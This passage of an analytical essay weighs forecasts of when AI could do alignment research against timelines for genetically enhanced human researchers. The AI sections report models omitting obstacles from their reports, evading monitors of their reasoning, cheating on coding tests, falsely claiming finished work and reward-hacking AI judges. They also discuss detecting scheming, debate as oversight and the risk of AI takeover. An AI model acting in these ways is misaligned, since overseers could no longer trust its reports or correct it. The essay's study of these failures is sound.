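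Three months later, the group moved its forecast dates much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Such a system would also have to do all the coding, so the forecast implies that the automated coder will probably arrive by the end of 2027 too. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

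METR's investigation of Anthropic caused most of this shift. METR estimated that scores on an internal capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On those figures, AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

*前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives reasons for caution. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, and at 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but the public version of the report omits the supporting evidence. Most of the tests in the index also have clear goals and checkable results, so the data behind the most aggressive forecast come mainly from the kind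 of task that agents already do well.

Other forecasters accept much of the same evidence but do not consider 2027 the likely date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested in August that AI could fully automate AI research and development by 2030 or 2031, according to a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032* (2026). He was speaking before METR published its findings.

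Paul Christiano, who co-invented the technique of training models on human ratings, is mainly concerned with a different event, an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. In his Hinton Lectures of November 2026, he said there is a high risk of this happening within three years. According to the host's introduction, Christiano expects much faster gains in capability within a year or two, as AI automates AI research. He stresses that any probability he gives is a subjective opinion. If he is right about the timing, enhanced people would very likely come too late, but his forecast gives no reason to think they would be unnecessary.

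The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is far more conservative. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's median date for AGI as 2050, where AGI means AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. That date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Someone holding both views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. The panel answered in April and May 2026, so it had not seen METR's findings either.

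### Benson-Tilsen's case against confidence

Benson-Tilsen rejects confidence in short timelines, meaning something like a probability above 80% that AGI arrives within 15 years. He knows of no convincing argument that researchers have already found the mechanisms that would produce an intelligence greater than ours. People still learn from far fewer examples than AI does, and he thinks they are much better at generating good new concepts. He attributes most of the rapid rise in AI's abilities to models absorbing skills that humans worked out and recorded. On this view, impressive performance where training data are plentiful is weak evidence that AI could work out such skills for itself.

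He also doubts that AI will greatly accelerate the research that matters most, because coding was never the bottleneck. Faster coding should shorten people's forecasts only if they already believe the remaining steps are mostly engineering.

The recent mathematics is a problem for the copying explanation, since nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to copy. But training against a proof checker could explain the success without implying similar ability in fields that have no checker. METR's report challenges Benson-Tilsen's second argument more directly. If AI is already speeding up overall progress by 70%, then either coding was a serious constraint or AI is contributing more than code. But METR's evidence comes mostly from scored tests, and Benson-Tilsen's account would predict the low share of agent papers with new concepts. His doubts are less persuasive about AI that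 automates coding than about AI that does conceptual alignment research, and A depends on AI doing both.

### From AI research to alignment research

An AI could meet the definition of a superhuman AI researcher and still be poor at conceptual alignment work. The definition depends on which staff a company would rather employ, and a company might prefer an all-AI staff that trained better models much faster, even if those AIs had bad judgement about what the models should value. AGI definitions are broader, but the Forecasting Research Institute's requires only 90th-percentile performance, which is below the top-expert level that A requires. The AI Futures Project's milestone of an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks fits A better. The project treats this as a separate step after the automated coder.

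AI models may also become more capable without becoming more trustworthy. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released externally to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI also found that the model was more likely than its predecessor to omit known obstacles when reporting its work, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A developer using it for conceptual research would have to rely heavily on the model's reports of its own work.

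AI companies will probably automate capability research first, because its results are easier to score. frmsaul points out that companies already have benchmarks for capability research and buy training tasks to improve it, while safety research has only a few narrow benchmarks and some small specialist suppliers. Simon Lermen, in *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, argues that automation will speed up capabilities more than alignment, at the same time as human oversight breaks down at scale. If he is right, the conceptual work in alignment will still move at human speed while the systems it concerns improve much faster.

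More alignment work and commercial pressure could narrow the gap. OpenAI's staff spent 77% more documented working weeks on safety and alignment in September 2026 than in January, the largest absolute increase of any major research area at the company, though this measures effort, not results. Halstead thinks that poor alignment and poor reasoning about evidence could also hold back the automated coder, because an agent that cheats or overstates its results is less useful to its employer. Companies would then have a commercial reason to fix those faults, but less reason to fix faults that appear only in work nobody can check.

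Three of the forecasts give usable values for A, assuming that AI does conceptual alignment research as soon as it reaches the forecast milestone. The early date is the end of 2027, from Lifland and colleagues. The middle date is 2031, the later end of Greenblatt's range. The late date is 2050, from the Forecasting Research Institute panel.

| Date A | Forecast | What AI can do by then |
|---|---|---|
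| Early: end of 2027 | Lifland and colleagues | Replace a company's entire human research staff |
| Middle: 2031 | Greenblatt | All AI research and development |
| Late: 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute panel | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation |

If conceptual work takes longer than the rest, the true A for each forecast is later than the one in the table. The 2027 forecast could be too early by the most, because its milestone is the furthest from covering conceptual work.

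## Why errors in AI-produced alignment research can escape detection

Even if AI does conceptual alignment research on schedule, enhanced people become unnecessary only if that research is reliable. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that developers could come to trust a large body of convincing but badly wrong research that appears to show a dangerous AI is safe. They set aside deliberate sabotage by an AI and argue that automating alignment research could fail even if no system intends harm.

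### Using each AI to assess the next

The plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise starts with an AI research agent, Agent 0, that developers have confirmed is not scheming, meaning strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Agent 0 and human researchers develop alignment techniques for a more capable Agent 1 and collect evidence about whether it is scheming. They combine that evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely Agent 1 is to be safe. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy Agent 1, which helps to assess Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence. The plan's proponents hope that each step is small enough for the current agent to manage.

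The assessment of Agent 1 also has to cover whether people will be able to judge its research, because the assessment of Agent 2 will depend on that research. A mistake in one assessment can therefore make every later one unreliable. If each assessment independently had a 2% chance of containing a serious undetected error, the chance of at least one such error in ten assessments would be about 18%.

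At first, people would still choose the targets and decide what the results meant, as they did in Anthropic's experiments. Later, agents would propose new research directions, invent the metrics and write the assessments, and people would review the results much as a funding body reviews the work it has funded. A flaw in a metric invented by an agent would affect all the research that used that metric.

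Much of this work consists of hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. (Other fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably recognise a picture of a bus even if they can't define exactly what makes it one.) One hard-to-supervise task is deciding what an experiment implies. Developers can't put a powerful AI in a position to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Somebody then has to judge how much those results reveal about the powerful AI in real use. Another is combining many results that might all be wrong for the same reason.

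Scientists have often accepted theories that turned out to be wrong. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. That error lasted for decades without causing serious harm. In alignment, an overoptimistic assessment leads developers to deploy a misaligned system, and they may discover the mistake only after the system has done irreversible damage.

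This argument is somewhat weaker if Leike is right that models will improve gradually, because many mistakes will then show up as small incidents that developers can learn from. It is strongest for the first system able to do irreversible damage, because developers have to assess that system correctly without that kind of warning.

### Why AI errors may be harder to spot than human ones

Human alignment researchers also make mistakes that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect the problem to be worse when AI does the research.

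Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones judges don't notice. Suppose 20 papers in 100 contain a serious error and reviewers can spot 15 of those errors. If training eliminates those 15, reviewers will find no serious errors, although five papers still have one. This is an improvement, but it becomes dangerous if people take the clean reviews to mean that nothing is wrong, or if training also teaches the agent to make bad work convincing.

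There is experimental evidence that training can produce errors that a judge misses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on maths problems by rewarding solutions that a weaker AI judge accepted. As training went on, the judge accepted more solutions, but fewer of them were correct. The researchers could see this only because they had an answer key that they had kept out of the training.

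AI agents may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A careful reviewer could catch that. But models can sometimes identify the author of a text from clues that people don't notice, and similar clues could reveal what a test is for.

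Errors can also escape detection because the agents are similar. Copies of one model have the same weights and training data, so a mistake one makes is likely to turn up in the others' work. Human researchers have common biases too, but they differ from one another much more than copies of a model do.

Agents can also produce far more research than people can read carefully. Reviewers in a hurry miss more errors, and the more papers an assessment draws on, the harder it is to trace which of them depend on the same dataset or assumption. Developers could base the assessment on a few key papers instead, but if an agent picks those papers, the developers have to trust its judgement.

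Finally, aligning a superintelligence may require arguments that people cannot follow, because the arguments use unfamiliar concepts or rely on patterns an AI has found in vast amounts of data. This is the most speculative of the five reasons, since it concerns research that doesn't exist yet, but it is also where more capable human reviewers might help the most.

Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks as evidence that current models already make serious errors. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These tests show that models misreport their work, but they are weak evidence that errors escape detection, because the developers caught the misreporting. Undetected errors are hard to demonstrate on any task where nobody knows the right answer.

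Reviewers who know about these problems can trust AI research less. They might treat a thousand AI-written papers as no stronger evidence than ten human-written ones. Progress would then be slow, but developers would know that they hadn't shown the next system to be safe. However, it is hard to work out how much less to trust the research, and even a modest error in the assumptions can change the answer enormously.

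### Ten studies that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each give evidence that the next AI is not scheming. All ten rely on the "persona selection model", a theory of why AI assistants behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten papers could be weaker than it appears.

Suppose that before any research there is a 50% chance that the next AI is scheming. An AI that isn't scheming passes every study, while one that is scheming has a 50% chance of passing each study. If ten studies are independent, a scheming AI has a 1 in 1,024 (1/2¹⁰) chance of passing them all. Out of 1,024 scheming AIs and 1,024 non-scheming ones, about 1,025 would pass all ten, and about one of those would be scheming. Ten passes therefore reduce the chance of scheming from 50% to about 0.1%.

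Suppose that all ten studies rely on the assumption that scheming leaves traces their methods can detect, and that there is a 10% chance this assumption is false. If it is false, a scheming AI passes all ten. Of the 1,024 scheming AIs, about 102 would pass for that reason and about one more by luck. The chance that an AI with ten passes is scheming is then 103 ÷ (103 + 1,024), or about 9%. That is more than 90 times the earlier figure, even though every study was carried out correctly.

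| Studies passed | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the doubtful assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

Doubling the number of studies from ten to twenty barely changes the chance of scheming when they all share the same assumption. Reducing the doubt about that assumption from 10% to 5% would lower the chance to about 5%. A huge AI workforce therefore does little to lower this chance if it keeps producing the same kind of study. Somebody has to identify the shared assumption and test it.

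Measurements of AI judges suggest that shared errors are common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, such as whether the first implies the second. He then calculated how many independent judges the nine were worth:

effective judges = number of judges ÷ [1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors]

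The average correlation was 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 ÷ 4.13). When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. At this correlation, adding more models could not raise the equivalent number of independent judges above about 2.6.

The equivalent figure for human annotators was 5.8, but the comparison is biased in their favour. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so any mistake most people made counted as correct. The result shows that the models often erred together, but not how much more independent people are.

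Using different models helps only partly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten AI judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. A developer that used only copies of its own best model would probably get correlations closer to the higher figures. Both studies looked at short judgements, so the correlations could be higher or lower for whole research projects.

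### The comparison with other sciences

Carlsmith takes the problem of evaluation seriously but is more hopeful about it. He points out that people often judge work partly by the process that produced it. Someone who can't check a string theory textbook may still trust it because physics professors wrote it. Researchers usually have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good research. For an AI, they would have to get that evidence by studying how it behaves on tasks they can check and by examining its internal workings.

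Carlsmith also argues that other sciences share this problem. Biologists and physicists have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, and they have a good record of reaching agreement. He thinks most empirical alignment research is similar. Companies will also want AI to do biology and other sciences, so they will have strong commercial reasons to learn how to evaluate its work. He is less hopeful about conceptual research, because philosophers, who have no experiments to settle their arguments, still disagree about a great deal after centuries.

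His best reply to Bowkis and colleagues is that automated empirical research could improve evaluation itself. AI agents could run huge numbers of experiments on supervising AI, on how training in one setting affects behaviour in another, and on reading a model's internal workings. People could then use the improved methods to judge conceptual research. In the example of the ten studies, they would test the shared assumption, perhaps by training a model to scheme and checking whether the methods detect it. A good result would reduce the 10% doubt but not remove it, because researchers would still have to judge whether a model trained to scheme resembles one that came to scheme by itself.

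Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can reach expert-level automation without major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. But he accepts that the case for an AI's safety is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk. The decision to deploy depends on this step, which worries Bowkis and colleagues most.

The comparison with other sciences also fails when it comes to testing the finished work. Mistakes in capability research eventually show up in objective tests such as sales. If a company wrongly believes that its new model is better, customers stop paying for it, and the company can try again. Alignment has no safe equivalent, because the decisive test would be to give an AI a real opportunity to do catastrophic harm and see whether it took it. Sales can't replace that test, since an AI that merely appears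 trustworthy may sell just as well as one that is. Carlsmith notes that errors in other fields may have lower stakes, and that those fields may be automated too late to help.

### Training on easier tasks

Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over to tasks they can't. For example, if they want an agent that can design experiments to reveal whether a model is honest, they could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since those predictions are easy to score. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty properly, the agent may only learn to predict the results of flawed tests. To find out whether the skill had carried over, people would have to judge the agent's experimental designs, which they can't do reliably.

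The evidence on this kind of transfer is mixed. Some earlier studies found that training on easy examples worked almost as well as training on hard ones, but *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found only limited transfer in either direction. Like the weak-to-strong experiments, these studies need questions with known answers, so they can't show whether a skill carries over to problems whose answers nobody can check.

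Like alignment research, writing has no exact scoring rule, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that people could still train models on it directly because they are good at recognising good writing. They therefore don't see AI's skill at writing as a counterexample, and they propose two better tests. In one, non-experts would supervise an AI on work that experts can grade. In the other, agents would attempt research questions that scientists answered only after the agents' training data ended. Success would be good evidence that a training method works somewhat beyond its supervisors' abilities, but relying on the method for superhuman research would still require extrapolating further.

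### Debate

Scalable oversight uses AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge well alone. In one version, called debate, two AIs argue for different answers and a person or weaker AI decides which is right. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend when an equally capable opponent is looking for its flaws.

Debate seems to help human judges somewhat. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had 507 people judge claims about unfamiliar scientific and technical topics in five experiments. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single AI adviser brought no improvement. The starting accuracy was low because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Judges chose between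 two answers, so even after reading a debate they were not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A weighted vote among several judges reached 65.3%.

Persuasive tricks can undo some of this benefit. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave 369 people AI-written debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the right person. The researchers had kept only manipulations that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the average debate would probably be less misleading. But training an AI to win debates would also select for tactics that change verdicts.

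Results with AI judges depend heavily on the models. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found a benefit in three of five pairings on code and logic problems. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge actually checked the critic's claims. In those three pairings, judges accepted fewer wrong answers, the improvement that matters most for safety. But these problems had checkable answers, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether debate would help in the same way on fuzzier ones.

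Debate can also make training more reliable. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their maths experiment, the model's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap to a model trained with the answer key (77.3%). More importantly, accuracy no longer declined as training continued. However, the critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing longer and longer critiques, until the researchers limited them to 150 words. That may be enough to point out a mistake in a calculation, but objections to a new theory of alignment could easily need more.

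None of these experiments deals with combining evidence that may share a flaw. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial theoretical answer. Suppose everyone agrees that a claim is true if most published papers support it, and an AI says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, the AI has misdescribed at least a sixth of the papers. An opponent who picks at random from the papers the AI counted as supportive has at least a one in four chance of finding a misdescribed one, and at least about a 94% chance after ten independent picks. If the AI says instead that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake would reverse the conclusion, and the opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. In that case, the protocol lets the opponent object that the argument is too fragile, and the AI loses the debate.

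This rule would expose the weakness in the ten studies if the safety assessment listed their shared assumption as a separate claim, because the whole case would then depend on that claim. If nobody had noticed the assumption, the studies would seem to support the case independently, and the assessment would pass. Checking each study separately wouldn't help either, because Li and colleagues count a claim as correct if the human judge accepts it, and a judge who shared the assumption would accept all ten.

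## How long genetic enhancement takes to produce researchers

More capable reviewers might notice an assumption that everyone else shares, but they would have to be grown up by the time developers need them. For people whose ability comes from genes chosen before birth, the date H at which they begin to contribute is a sum:

H = year in which the method works + about 1 year for IVF and pregnancy + about 20 years of childhood and training

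The last two terms come to 21 years for every genetic method. Twenty is young for a researcher, and anyone who thinks 25 more realistic should add five years to each date. (Treatments for adult brains would skip childhood, but they face obstacles of their own.)

The timeline differs between genetic methods only in the year the method starts to work. Companies already sell embryo selection, but its effect is far too small to produce the people Benson-Tilsen wants. The methods that might be strong enough still require solving open problems in cell biology.

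### Choosing among embryos

In IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs in the laboratory and transfers one of the resulting embryos to the womb. With embryo selection, a company first reads each embryo's DNA and calculates a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score. Embryo selection doesn't alter any DNA, so the parents can only choose from the genetic combinations they happened to produce.

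The average gain, compared with picking an embryo at random, is:

gain = expected maximum of n draws × within-family spread × accuracy of the score

The expected maximum is how many standard deviations above the mean the best of n random draws lies, on average. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.

The within-family spread, or how much full siblings differ, is smaller than the population's 15 points because siblings resemble one another. Their scores correlate at about 0.5, so half the variance is within families, and the spread is 15 × √0.5, or about 10.6 points.

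A polygenic score's accuracy is its correlation with actual ability among siblings, which equals the square root of the share of sibling variance that the score explains. The embryo-screening company Nucleus Genomics puts that share at about 19%, according to the news site Freedom Bunker, which would make the accuracy √0.19, or about 0.44.

With five embryos, the gain is 1.16 × 10.6 × 0.44, or about 5 IQ points. With ten, it is 1.54 × 10.6 × 0.44, or about 7.

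| Embryos to choose from | Expected maximum | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 15 |

Each additional embryo adds less than the one before. Even a thousand embryos would give a gain of only about one standard deviation, and Benson-Tilsen calls a method weak if it gives less than that.

Better genetic scores would not change this much either. The independent writer Gwern estimated that common genetic variants explain about a third of the variation in intelligence test scores, which would limit the gain from choosing among ten embryos to about 9 points. Nucleus says its score already captures about 62% of the common genetic variance in cognitive ability. If so, a score that captured all of it would raise the gain from 7 points to about 9 (7 ÷ √0.62), the same as Gwern's limit.

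Patients would often gain less than the formula predicts, because the chosen embryo may not implant. If a couple with five embryos has to use the second-best, the average gain falls from about 5 points to about 2. Some couples have only one viable embryo, so they cannot select.

A gain of 7 IQ points would do little to increase the number of exceptional people. If IQ follows a bell curve even at the extremes, a child selected from ten embryos would be about four times as likely as other children to have an IQ above 160, but the chance would still be about one in 7,600. If parents selected 1% of all children this way, the number of people above 160 in that generation would rise by about 3%.

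### Nucleus and its critics

In September 2026, Nucleus launched a set of genetic models called Vitruvian. Its founder, Kian Sadeghi, said that the intelligence model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026) points out that 14.3 points is the expected gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Few parents would otherwise have received the lowest-scoring embryo. Freedom Bunker reports that the company's whitepaper puts the gain over an average embryo at about 7 points with ten embryos and about 5 with five. The formula gives the same results, so these estimates are sound if the 19% is right.

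A 2019 study in *Cell* estimated gains of about 2.5 points from five embryos and 3 from ten. By the same formula, a score that produces those gains explains only 3% to 4% of the variance among siblings. Nucleus therefore claims to explain about five times as much variance, but this only roughly doubles the gain, which depends on the square root of the variance explained.

Some improvement since 2019 is plausible, but polygenic scores can look more accurate than they are. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early studies picked up variants that were just common in well-off families or ethnic groups. Such variants can predict who does well in a large population without causing any of the difference. Because siblings share a family background, scores that rely on these variants are much worse at predicting differences between siblings, which embryo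 selection depends on entirely. An expert quoted in *Nucleus Genomics faces criticism as it and other firms promise embryo optimization* (2025) warned that companies' headline figures will be large overestimates unless someone validates the scores within families.

Nucleus says it has now done this for its intelligence score, using about 40,000 siblings in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. This is the right kind of test and a serious answer to the earlier criticism. But the result comes from the company's own whitepaper and applies to people of European ancestry. Nucleus measured "IQ" with the Biobank's test of verbal and numerical reasoning. It also adjusted the 19% for the test's unreliability, so that figure estimates how well the score would predict a perfect measurement of ability. None of this measures the wisdom and judgement that Benson-Tilsen also wants.

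A week before the Vitruvian launch, the US advertising industry's watchdog, the National Advertising Division, recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately determine which embryo will be smartest. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the watchdog also found exaggerated claims about disease risk, height and eye colour. Nucleus said it would appeal.

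The watchdog's finding is compatible with an average gain of several IQ points. A score with an accuracy of 0.44 can't reliably identify the smartest child, but parents using it would pick the more intelligent of two siblings about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. About a quarter of children selected from ten embryos would still have a lower IQ than expected from a random embryo.

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), the leading US professional body for fertility doctors, opposes the practice. *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (December 2025), an ASRM opinion, describes polygenic screening for disease as "nascent and unproven" and advises clinics not to offer it. ASRM also says that nobody should use the technology to select for traits such as intelligence, but it places trait selection outside reproductive medicine and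 declines to discuss it. The opinion is good evidence of professional resistance, which could slow adoption, but it does not test the claimed 5 to 7 points.

ASRM's objections to disease screening also apply to screening for intelligence. Researchers build polygenic scores mostly from data on adults of European ancestry who grew up decades ago, and the same variants may have different effects on children growing up in a different environment. Many variants also affect more than one trait, so choosing an embryo for one trait can unintentionally change another.

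Nobody will know for many years how well the scores predicted the abilities of selected children. According to D'Agostino's *Optimized Offspring* (2026), the first company to sell polygenic embryo screening, Genomic Prediction, began in 2019. The oldest children screened this way are therefore about six. The bioethicist Jim Tabery said in CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* that predictions of traits such as height and eye colour are mostly "not very accurate at all". Sadeghi replied that his company offers predictions, not guarantees.

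Cost also limits how many children will soon be born from selected embryos. D'Agostino puts the price of Nucleus's package of IVF and screening at about $40,000. Another company, Orchid Health, charges $2,500 per embryo on top of an IVF cycle that starts at around $15,000.

### Getting beyond a few points

Strong enhancement requires either direct changes to the genome or far more selection than one batch of embryos allows. In vitro gametogenesis, making eggs or sperm from other cells in the laboratory, would remove the shortage of eggs and could give a couple hundreds of embryos to choose from. But choosing once from a hundred embryos adds only about 12 points with Nucleus's score, so the main benefit would come from selecting repeatedly.

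Laboratories could take cells from the best embryo in a batch, turn them into eggs or sperm, fertilise again and select from the next batch. Repeating this would produce several generations in the laboratory, with no child born until the last round. If every round of choosing the best of ten added as much as the first, ten rounds would add about 70 points. The real total would be lower, because each round leaves less genetic variation to select from.

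Benson-Tilsen proposes a version called iterated meiotic selection, which works on cells instead of embryos. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, shuffles a person's two sets of chromosomes and gives each new cell one mixed set. A laboratory would make cells undergo meiosis, score the results, combine two of the best into a cell with a full genome, and repeat. If someone learns to produce such cells in a form that keeps growing in the laboratory, Benson-Tilsen estimates that the whole process would take a few months and very roughly $100,000. Those months are negligible compared with a 20-year childhood, so the wait before birth depends on how long it takes to invent the technique.

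Chromosome selection gives a larger gain than embryo selection because it chooses each chromosome separately. Parents who pick a high-scoring embryo have to accept its low-scoring chromosomes too. If each of a child's 46 chromosomes contributed equally to the differences between siblings, choosing the best of ten versions of every chromosome would give √46, or about 6.8, times the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos. With Nucleus's score, that would be about 48 points instead of 7. But chromosome selection would require isolating the chosen chromosomes and assembling them in one working cell without damaging them.

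Editing could introduce variants that neither parent has, but it requires more knowledge than selection does. Selection can use a score based on variants that sit near the ones affecting the brain, because parents usually pass them on together, whereas an editor has to change the variants that have the effect. According to MeteoWeb, Nucleus's intelligence model uses about seven million variants, which suggests that the effects are spread thinly. If each useful edit added a quarter of an IQ point (an invented number), a gain of 50 points would require 200 correct edits in one cell.

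### The estimate of over 50 points

Benson-Tilsen's case for strong enhancement in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* depends on a short calculation. He starts from a published polygenic score that explains more than 12% of the variation in IQ. Its correlation with IQ is therefore √0.12, or about 0.35, which he rounds down to a third. If a laboratory raised the polygenic score by ten standard deviations, the expected rise in IQ would be a third of that:

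10 × 1/3 ≈ 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 IQ points

The result depends heavily on how much of the score's predictive power is causal. If the variants themselves explain only 5%, and background differences account for the rest of the 12%, the gain falls to about 34 points (10 × √0.05 × 15). If Nucleus's 19% is right, the gain rises to about 65. The sibling tests therefore matter for strong methods as well as for the product Nucleus sells now.

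A more serious weakness is that the calculation assumes the effects keep adding up far outside the range in which anyone has measured them. Nobody has ever had a score ten standard deviations above average, and the odds against a random person having one are worse than 10²³ to one. Variants that each help slightly in an ordinary genome might help less, or cause harm, when almost all of them occur together.

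Another objection is that if these variants make people more intelligent and intelligence helped our ancestors, evolution should already have made them universal, unless they have hidden drawbacks. Benson-Tilsen replies that natural selection removes harmful mutations only at a limited rate, so many slightly harmful ones remain for people to remove. Some drawbacks may also matter less today. For example, a brain that uses more energy is a much smaller burden when food is plentiful. These are good reasons to expect some room for improvement, but they don't show that there is room for ten standard deviations.

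A gain of 50 IQ points would not reach Benson-Tilsen's target of 205 in most families. A child who would otherwise have had an average IQ would reach 150, and about one person in 2,300 already has an IQ that high. Choosing exceptional parents would help only partly, because their children tend to be closer to the average than they are. Benson-Tilsen attributes about 70% of the variation in IQ to genes. If so, two parents at 160 could expect a child at about 142, and another 50 points would bring the child to 192. With the 65 points implied by Nucleus's score, the child would just pass 205.

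### The step nobody has solved

A cell can have the right genome and still be unable to develop into a healthy child, because it also needs the right epigenetic state. This is the pattern of chemical marks and packaging on its DNA that controls which genes are active. Eggs and sperm acquire special patterns as they form, and an embryo needs them because some genes must be active in the copy from one parent and silent in the copy from the other. Skin cells and laboratory-grown stem cells lack these patterns, and an embryo made from cells with the wrong patterns may die or develop abnormally.

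Benson-Tilsen wrote in 2024 that researchers still had to learn which epigenetic state leads to healthy development and how to put a chosen cell into that state. He described the second problem as the main bottleneck. In vitro gametogenesis, iterated meiotic selection, and editing stem cells and then turning them into eggs, sperm or embryos all depend directly on solving it. Chromosome selection might partly avoid it by taking chromosomes from natural eggs, sperm or newly fertilised embryos, which already have the right epigenetic marks.

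The most notable genetic advance of 2026 was in embryo editing, which works on cells that already have natural epigenetic marks. In June, a team led by the geneticist Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported using base editing on single-cell human embryos. Unlike the standard CRISPR-Cas9 method, base editing changes individual letters of DNA without cutting both strands. D'Agostino reports that it caused far less chromosome damage than earlier CRISPR-Cas9 experiments had. This is progress on safety, although the paper had not yet been peer reviewed.

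The experiment was still very far from strong enhancement. The team edited two sites in the genome, and nobody carried the embryos to term (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*). Egli himself says the technique isn't ready for reproductive use.

Direct embryo editing also leaves little time for a long series of edits, because a single-cell embryo soon divides. An editing mistake can end up throughout the child's body. Stem cells would let a laboratory make some edits, grow copies, discard the damaged ones and continue, but they bring back the epigenetic problem. Columbia's method could therefore become safe enough to prevent a disease caused by a single variant long before anyone could use it to add 50 IQ points.

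Commercial interest in embryo editing is growing. Nucleus supported the Columbia research, and its chief clinical officer co-wrote the paper. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has backed Preventive, a startup researching embryo editing. Alexis Komor, a pioneer of genome editing, called the Columbia study a "gateway to embryo editing to do enhancements" and worries that the United States has no strict oversight of such work. In that warning, she gives no date for a method strong enough to matter for alignment research.

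Public opposition could delay that date even if the biology works. Benson-Tilsen calls germline engineering the most politically contentious approach, and he accepts that the children can't consent to it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui caused worldwide shock when he allowed embryos he had edited with CRISPR to be carried to term. His case shows that a determined scientist can produce edited children without general approval, but a programme to raise many highly capable researchers would need many more parents and clinics, and much more money.

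### The dates

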